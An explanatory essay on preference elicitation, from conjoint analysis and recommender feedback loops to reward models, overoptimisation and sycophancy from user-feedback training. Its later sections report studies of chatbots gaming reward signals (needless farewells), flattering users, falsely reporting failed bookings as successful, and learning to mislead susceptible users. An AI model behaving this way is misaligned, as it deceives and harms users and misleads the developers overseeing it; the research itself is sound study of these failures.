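*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, extended this idea to products with many features. The method treats each possible set of part-worths as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Every answer rules out the points on one side of a flat cut, and the remaining points form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. The program finds the centre of this solid and the direction in which it is longest, which is the combination of features whose value is least certain. It then designs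 products so that the next cut passes through the centre at right angles to that direction. If the value of the battery is known to within $20 but the value of the screen only to within $300, the next question is designed to narrow the range for the screen.

A cut through the centre makes the possible answers about equally likely, given the information the program has. Toubia and colleagues call this choice balance. It differs from utility balance, the pairing of options with nearly equal estimated value. A respondent who would pay $350 for the battery finds the $200 question easy, even though the program couldn't predict the answer. When the researchers used the method to survey 354 people about executive education, 95 per cent of those who began the questions finished them.

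They also compared it with other ways of choosing 16 questions, simulating 1,000 respondents in each condition. The table gives the average error in the part-worths, relative to their typical size, after estimation with hierarchical Bayes.

| | Polyhedral questions | Random questions | One fixed, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
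| Noisy answers, varied tastes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Noisy answers, similar tastes | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

Adapting the questions helped only when people answered accurately, as Chapelle and Harchaoui had found. Even then, random questions did almost as well, partly because they varied across respondents.

The estimates in the noisy rows are poor because the method treats every answer as certain. Suppose the battery is worth $120 to the respondent, who accepts it at $200 by mistake. The program will never ask about a price below $200 again. The respondent correctly refuses at $300, $250, $225 and $212.50, and the program settles on about $206. More questions would only move the estimate closer to $200.

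In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues note that after one wrong answer, the true part-worths lie outside every later polyhedron. In their simulation, the polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few questions. Their method penalises large part-worths and allows for answers that don't fit. With noisy answers and hierarchical Bayes estimation, it did about 12 per cent better than the polyhedral method on average, compared with 3 per cent when answers were accurate. In *Probabilistic polyhedral methods for adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) also corrected the original method by accounting for response errors in both the choice of questions and the estimates.

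### Pairs of nearly equal value

The case for utility balance comes from the logistic formula. If p is the chance that someone chooses the first option, one answer gives an amount of information about a feature's weight equal to

p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)².

The first two terms multiply to 0.25 when the choice is 50–50 and to 0.09 when it is 90–10. An evenly balanced pair therefore gives almost three times as much information as a 90–10 pair, if the options differ equally in their features. A fast laptop with a short battery life and a slow one with a long battery life make a good pair. The respondent has to think hard about the trade-off, which is also why the answer is informative.

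This argument applies to choices, but the most widely used adaptive method, Sawtooth Software's Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, asked respondents to rate on a numerical scale how strongly they preferred one product to another. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that balance makes such questions less efficient, by 26.5 per cent in one simulation. In a survey about laptop bags, the errors in people's answers were 16 per cent larger with Sawtooth's adaptive questions than with a fixed set.

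They also found a bias. Suppose a longer battery life is worth 3 points to a respondent and a smaller screen is worth 2, so the battery should come out ahead by 1. The first answer is wrong by 2 points, equally often in either direction. For simplicity, assume the second answer is exact. The program next asks about whichever feature now seems less valuable, because that makes the question more balanced.

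| Error in first answer | First answer | Second answer | Estimate for battery | Estimate for screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Battery ahead by 3 | Screen is worth 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| −2 | Screen ahead by 1 | Battery is worth 3 | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Average | | | 4 | 3 |

The errors average zero, but both estimates are 1 too high. That is an error of 50 per cent for the smaller value and 33 per cent for the larger. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A program that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap tends to pick one whose gap it has underestimated.

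In the main simulation, this inflated the weight on price more than the weights on valuable features, which lowered the estimates of what people would pay. The most valuable feature of a laptop bag was worth $150 to the simulated buyers, but the estimate was $142. A company that could add the feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* replied that the problem disappears if researchers base their estimates on the likelihood, the probability of all the answers they received. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) reconcile the two positions in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*. The estimates approach the truth as data accumulate if the first questions don't depend on the respondent's tastes and the researcher keeps every answer that influenced a later question. Hauser and Toubia had left out the preliminary questions when they fitted their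 estimates. The guarantee applies to large amounts of data, so estimates from a short survey can still be biased, as in the example with two answers.

The bias may not affect annotators who only mark the better answer. Hauser and Toubia found no significant bias of this kind in polyhedral choice questions. Danaf and colleagues' condition is more relevant to a chatbot that learns each user's tastes by asking adaptive questions. If the developer deletes the opening questions for being crude, the remaining questions reflect the user's tastes in a way the fitted model doesn't account for.

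### Robots that ask easier questions

Robotics researchers found a more basic flaw in a popular rule for choosing questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that must learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. At first, any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the one the person prefers. The robot therefore splits the range in half and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, two speeds that hardly anyone could tell apart.

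The rule, called volume removal, looks for questions whose answer the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical movements scores as high as any question can, because the person will pick each one half the time. The answer to that question reveals nothing. They proposed maximising the information gain instead:

the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own average uncertainty.

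Suppose half of all people like fast movements and half like slow ones. The robot's uncertainty about a person's answer is then 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, whichever two speeds it shows. If the speeds are so close that people pick the one they like only 55 per cent of the time, their uncertainty is 0.993 bits and the gain is 0.007 bits. If the speeds are far apart and people pick the one they like 95 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.71 bits, about a hundred times as much. In simulations, the robot learned faster with this rule than with volume removal, and people who tried it with a real robot found its questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each question and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty.

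Conjoint researchers had already guarded against the worst case, a question whose answer reveals nothing about preferences. Toubia and colleagues required every possible answer to rule out some possible preferences, and their program discarded duplicate products.

Whether close pairs are bad questions depends on how people make mistakes. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, assume that the error rate is the same however close the options are. Under that assumption, close pairs don't produce less reliable answers, so the program can concentrate on questions whose answers it can't predict. They cite the polyhedral papers as earlier work on the same problem, so some machine-learning researchers knew this part of conjoint analysis by 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published their method.

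Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips on which the three networks in their reward model disagreed, and on some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. The networks may have disagreed most about unusual clips, so the reward model learned too little about the policy's ordinary behaviour, which random pairs represent better. The chosen pairs being harder to judge can't be the reason, because in this test a program with access to the true reward gave the answers.

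### What people never had the chance to click

A search engine or shop influences the data it collects, even if it never asks users a question. In a 2005 eye-tracking study, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped Google's top two results for some participants, who still tended to click whichever came first. Many people don't look at results further down the page.

If the company knows how likely people are to look at each position, it can correct for this with propensity weighting. Let p be the chance that a user looks at an item. The estimated number of clicks if everyone had looked is

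the sum, over all the actual clicks, of 1/p.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with two films.

| | Film at the top | Film further down |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor looks at it | 90% | 30% |
| Actual clicks | 270 | 180 |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 |
| Estimated clicks if everyone had looked | 300 | 600 |

The lower film has fewer clicks but is twice as popular among people who notice it. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the weights in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to sample some people than others. Joachims, Tobias Schnabel and others applied the idea to recommendations and search results in 2016 and 2017. To measure p, the chance that people look at a given position, a company can move the same result between positions at random. If it gets 30 per cent of clicks at the top and 10 per cent in fifth place, people look at fifth place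 a third as often.

The correction becomes less reliable as p gets smaller. When p is 0.01, one accidental click counts as 100. If the system never shows an item, there are no clicks to weight.

Without a correction, the errors can build up. Suppose two films are equally good, and half the people who notice either one will play it. The first film happens to get one more play on the first day, so the program puts it at the top. The next 1,000 visitors play it 450 times and the other film 150 times. These plays look like strong evidence that the first film is three times as popular, so the program keeps it at the top.

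In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated such a feedback loop for whole populations. A recommender suggested items, simulated users chose partly from the suggestions, and the recommender trained again on their choices. The users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off. Their tastes were fixed in the simulation, whereas a real system may also change what people like.

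Danaf and colleagues show that a system can learn from its own recommendations if it models people's choices correctly and keeps the right data. They simulated 10,000 people who each chose among travel subscriptions 16 times. The first two menus were random, and later ones contained the three plans the system predicted the person would like best. The simulated people considered every plan on the menu, so the researchers knew which plans each person had seen. A real recommender has no record of which titles a viewer noticed, so it still needs something like propensity weights.

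### The order of two answers

Annotators are supposed to read both answers, so developers don't have to guess which one they noticed. The order can still influence them. Statisticians had a model for this by 1977, when Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log odds of choosing the first answer = its score − the other answer's score + c.

If c is 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins 60 per cent of the time. A developer who always put the new model's answer first would mistake this for an improvement. Showing the answers in random order removes almost all of the error. With a true score gap of 1, the better answer then wins 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent if order had no effect.

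AI judges can be much more sensitive to order than that. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65 per cent of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24 per cent. To correct for this, they counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer both times, and treated everything else as a tie. This takes twice as many judgements, which is affordable with AI judges but expensive with people.

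### Answers that the model never writes

Which answers annotators see matters much more than where those answers appear on the screen. When all the answers come from the model in training, annotators can't reward anything it doesn't write. If every answer ends with a summary, no comparison shows whether people want one. In conjoint terms, the feature has only one level, so its part-worth can't be estimated. The reward model still scores summaries, but that score depends on earlier data or chance. Even when the answers do vary, their mix can matter, since Shirali and colleagues showed that changing how often an answer appears can reverse a pooled ranking.

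A developer could in principle apply propensity weights here, with better information than a search engine has, because a language model can calculate the probability of each answer it writes. But a long answer may have a probability of one in many trillions, so a few weights would far outweigh all the rest. Standard reward models weight every comparison equally. Developers who want variety can include answers from older versions of the model or from other models.

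Preference learning also needs answers from the current model, to avoid failures like the endless Pong rallies that came from using only early comparisons. Christiano and colleagues started with clips from an untrained policy and spread the remaining questions throughout training, asking half as often once training had run for twice as long. The early comparisons gave the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones kept it up to date as the policy's behaviour changed.

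### When the score keeps rising and quality falls

Conjoint analysis has a simple version of reward overoptimisation. In the earlier laptop study, going from 8 to 14 hours of battery life was worth 1.0, or about 0.17 per hour. A program that assumed the same rate for longer battery lives would score a 38-hour battery 4.0 higher than a 14-hour one. Since a $200 saving was worth 0.6, it would predict that buyers would pay an extra $1,333. No respondent saw such a laptop, and most people can charge theirs overnight. The usual safeguard is to search only among levels that the survey tested, but there is no such list of levels for a chatbot's answers.

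The winner's curse affects the search as well. Suppose a model writes 16 answers whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and just as large. On average, the highest-scoring answer scores 2.5 above the mean but is only 1.25 above it in true quality, which is still much better than a typical answer. Quality falls only if the search reaches answers that the reward model overrates by more and more, such as increasingly padded ones.

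Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen in 2020. People liked the summaries better after a little training against the reward model, but after heavy training they liked them less, while the predicted preference kept rising. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the pattern in detail. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised against the smaller ones. With d as a measure of how far the system had moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), the change in quality according to the large model closely followed

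d × (α − β × d) for picking the best of n answers, and
d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak when picking the best of about 150 answers, and much larger values of n would lower it. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve quality at a given distance from that model, so it worked much like stopping early. Because the judge was also a model, the exact curves may not hold for human judges.

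In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that choosing the answer an imperfect reward model scores highest can give worse results as the number of answers to choose from grows. Their alternative is less likely to choose high-scoring answers that the starting model would rarely write, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of answers grows. This resembles the conjoint researcher's rule of staying within the tested range, except that the limit is gradual.

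Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty used in RLHF from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, not from marketing or recommender systems. In 2017, Jaques and colleagues had used a method from control theory to keep a melody-writing network close to the music it had learned from. Asking for new judgements during training has a clearer link to recommender research, through APRIL.

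## What happens when user reactions become the reward?

Annotators cost money, but users of a popular service react to it for free millions of times a day by clicking, replying, tapping a heart or coming back the next morning. Social media companies trained their ranking systems on such reactions for years before chatbot developers did. They changed what they counted several times after finding that the old measures rewarded the wrong things.

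### From clicks to satisfaction surveys

YouTube at first recommended the videos that people were most likely to click, which favoured misleading titles and pictures. In 2012 it switched to watch time. But people can watch something for an hour and regret it, so YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate a video they had watched from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, wrote in a 2021 blog post that only videos rated four or five count towards what the company calls valued watch time. Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. That model works much like a reward model, since it learns from a small number of deliberate judgements to predict how people would judge other cases.

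Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018 to favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other. Mark Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site but thought the time would be better spent. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that the new score gave a like one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment 30. Angry arguments produce a lot of comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Comments were a poor measure of what was arguably a better goal.

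Companies still have good reasons to use behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, through either surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend". Behavioural data covers every user. People answering a survey may also describe the tastes they would like to have, then watch something else. A company can also test a ranking by showing it to a random group of users and measuring whether they use the service more. Twitter ran such tests and found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first.

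### What Twitter users said they wanted

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet. According to code the company published, it multiplied the probability of each kind by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 5 per cent chance of liking a political jibe and a 4 per cent chance of replying. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235 and the jibe scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.565. The jibe ranks higher, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

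Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to find out whether users wanted such a feed. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the difference between Twitter's ranking and the newest-first list, in standard deviations.

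| | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose. For political tweets, however, it made the feed angrier and chose tweets that users wanted less. Both lists drew on accounts users had chosen to follow, or started from those choices, so users' taste in accounts can't easily explain the difference.

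The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new list was happier, less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers also tested a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, which greatly reduced it without giving people more tweets from their own side. That improvement came from the researchers' judgement about what is good for public debate, not from anything users had asked for.

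The study covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show that the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on how people felt about the other side.

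### A chatbot trained on hearts

Meta took the same step with its chatbot, and in this case the influence of recommender systems is documented. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that their approach draws on the long history of learning from clicks, views and likes, and cite Facebook's recommendation model as an example. They argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines don't represent the people who use the product.

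Meta AI users can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do this for about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose this reaction partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. New users who gave hearts to a share of messages 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For a thumbs up, the odds were 5 per cent higher. These are only correlations, and people who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and come back more often.

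Researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. Unlike an annotator's choice, a heart involves no comparison, so the model estimates the probability of a heart directly instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers counted messages without a heart as negative examples, although most users never react to messages they like. Television recommenders had the same difficulty interpreting programmes that nobody in the household watched.

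The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but gave hearts different weights. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
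| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

The chatbot also said goodbye too often. Users tend to add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is reward overoptimisation with live users. A farewell was a sign that a conversation had gone well until the chatbot could earn reward by producing one.

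Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the 28 per cent gain came while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. They relied on the safety reward to correct for the refusals. The live test counted heart reactions, so it doesn't show whether users of the more cheerful chatbot were more likely to come back.

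Meta's researchers also recommend checking the predicted hearts before a release, together with helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to block versions that users would like less. They base this on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, across which the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that followed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

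OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and newer data. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

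OpenAI is less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes may each have contributed, although each had looked beneficial when tested alone. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

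To establish what the thumbs data did, OpenAI would have needed to train the same model with and without it, and its account describes no such comparison. Meta's researchers did make that comparison for hearts, so the evidence that hearts produced needless farewells is stronger than the evidence that thumbs produced GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI's account is better evidence of how user reactions affect release decisions than of how they affect training. Whatever the thumbs data did in training, users' approval persuaded the company to release a version that its own testers had doubts about.

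### How common sycophancy is

Researchers first measured sycophancy in chatbots trained on the choices of paid annotators, not on user feedback. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that five chatbots often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them, and praised a piece of writing more if the user said they liked it. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to annotators' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, much as in a conjoint study. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the annotators chose. The annotators were themselves the users, since they had written the messages to the chatbot.

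However, training against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and some sycophancy was present before such training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it remains unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text models first learn from.

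In the largest recent study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper describes a test with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. Reddit voters may be harsher than friends would be. The models are also now more than a year old, so the figures don't measure how much the models of late 2026 flatter people.

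The same researchers asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher and trusted it more. A developer who compared the chatbots on users' ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic one was better.

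### What three weeks of agreement did

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no chatbot. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one became more inclined to take personal problems to it relative to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble.

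In a separate test with 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues report a result that doesn't fit well with those of Cheng and colleagues. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. The two teams asked different questions and made different comparisons. In at least one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering answer with one that told users they were wrong, so part of the difference they measured may come from the criticism.

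Users may not be able to correct for sycophancy themselves. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that they are unlikely to notice it, and that models tuned to be warm become more sycophantic and less reliable. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude for signs that Claude had undermined users' judgement. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, but users rated conversations with the potential to undermine their judgement more highly than others.

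### Why it can pay to change the user

The systems described so far learn what people like and supply it. A system that plans ahead can also earn more reward by changing what people like. Suppose a recommender can show someone a calm news report or a video full of outrage. The person would watch the report for 6 minutes and the video for 4. But watching the video would give them a taste for outrage, and the next day they would watch a similar one for 9 minutes.

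| | Calm report both days | Outraged video both days |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched on the first day | 6 | 4 |
| Minutes watched on the second day | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |
| Total if tastes had not changed | 12 | 8 |

A program that maximises only today's viewing shows the report. If it maximises viewing over both days, it shows the video instead, because losing 2 minutes today gains 3 tomorrow. It can learn this just by trying both and counting the minutes, so nobody has to design it to manipulate people.

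Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this with simulated users. They calculated each item's value to a user as in matrix factorisation, and users chose among items by a version of McFadden's logit formula. The users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a recommender could get more reward from them.

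The recommender that planned ahead moved most users towards one of those tastes, and the one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser extent. To judge the change, the researchers asked how much users would have valued the same items with the tastes they started with, and with the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained a third recommender to do well on all three measures.

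| | Next choice only | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users as they became | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by the tastes they would have developed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead looks like a clear improvement by the usual measure, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The third recommender avoided this problem but got about 30 per cent less engagement. In the news example, adding the last two rows gives 24 for the report and 21 for the video, so the same remedy would still recommend the report.

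Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a recommender could earn more reward by changing its users, and they acknowledge that real services may not work this way. The experiment shows that this incentive is enough to make a recommender change users when it has the opportunity, but it can't show how often that opportunity exists in real services.

### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

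Williams and colleagues tested a similar idea with chatbots. They trained Llama 3, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, most of whom were played by a language model. In one setting, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it at first and rate the chatbot more highly. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks and more users went ahead. In another setting, a booking failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

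Every user in these tests rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made only some users susceptible, as few as 2 per cent, in conversations about personal problems. The chatbot still learned to encourage things like drug use among those users while giving the rest sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by descriptions of their character in the prompt, even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

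A small calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs up from 80 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of susceptible ones, and encouragement gets the reverse. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, honest advice for everyone earns an approval rate of 78.8 per cent. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises it to 80 per cent. Training pushes towards the higher figure, and a developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement without seeing that the susceptible users were worse off.

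Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not ones tailored to a particular person. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person judging it, and the researchers expect the problem to be worse if developers train a separate model for each user.

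The model didn't need long-term planning to learn harmful behavior, since each conversation had only one or two exchanges. Longer conversations made training unstable and didn't make the model more harmful. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their argument requires only that a few real users reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They didn't test how quickly a model trained on a company's ordinary mixture of rewards would learn to find those users.

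### Eight weeks of covert argument

The danger would be much greater if chatbots could easily change people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 real people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

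The result for the open conversation agrees with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI systems beat champion debaters and traced the advantage to how much information the systems could produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length. An argument slipped into a conversation about something else has far less room for information. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign that the persuasion seen in experiments has carried over to the real world.

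These findings count against the fear that a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They are weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot only has to agree with what the user already believes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their views. The covert chatbot also followed fixed instructions and had not been trained on participants' reactions to learn what worked.

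### What developers can do

One option is to ask users for ratings later, once they have seen the results of the advice. Anthropic found that people who appeared to have acted on a chatbot's distorted advice tended to rate the conversation poorly, although similar conversations usually got high ratings. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues showed evaluators the simulated consequences of an answer before asking for their judgement, and chatbots trained on those judgements misled people less. Delay helps when users discover that the advice was bad, but not when the system has changed what they want, because someone who has acquired a taste for outrage will rate the recommendations highly even after a delay.

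A delayed question can also be about the wrong thing. People in the three-week study kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drop in social satisfaction only by asking participants about their friends and family and comparing randomly assigned groups. Companies already run randomised tests, so they could add such questions, but the tests would have to run for weeks.

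Mixing user reactions with other rewards limits the damage, but how much depends on how the developer combines them. Meta's three reward models each scored answers to a separate set of prompts, so a needless farewell to an ordinary user didn't lower the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for predicted heart reactions only if it is also highly helpful. OpenAI's account shows that adding new rewards can also weaken the effect of an old one that was preventing a problem nobody was testing for.

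Filtering the feedback does not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues had a second language model discard conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75 per cent of the training material, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in conversations about personal problems. It improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a harmful model look safe.

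The usual penalty in RLHF limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, but not how much it changes its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues' remedy limits that change, but it requires an estimate of what people would have come to like otherwise. They used random recommendations as a crude stand-in. A company could get a better estimate from a group of users who keep an older or simpler version of the service. Even then, a strict limit would discourage the service from introducing someone to music they later come to love.

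Even if a company removes user reactions from training, it still selects for flattery, though more slowly, when it tests many versions of a model and always releases the one users like best. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users had been more likely to return daily to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user tests look good.

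The question has become more pressing as people bring more personal matters to chatbots. In *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (November 2026), Guyot reported that nearly 15 per cent of conversations with ChatGPT concern life advice, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that overconfident answers can inflame a conflict. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it doesn't measure success by time spent but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than time spent, but a sycophantic chatbot also gets them. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to one were more willing to use it again.
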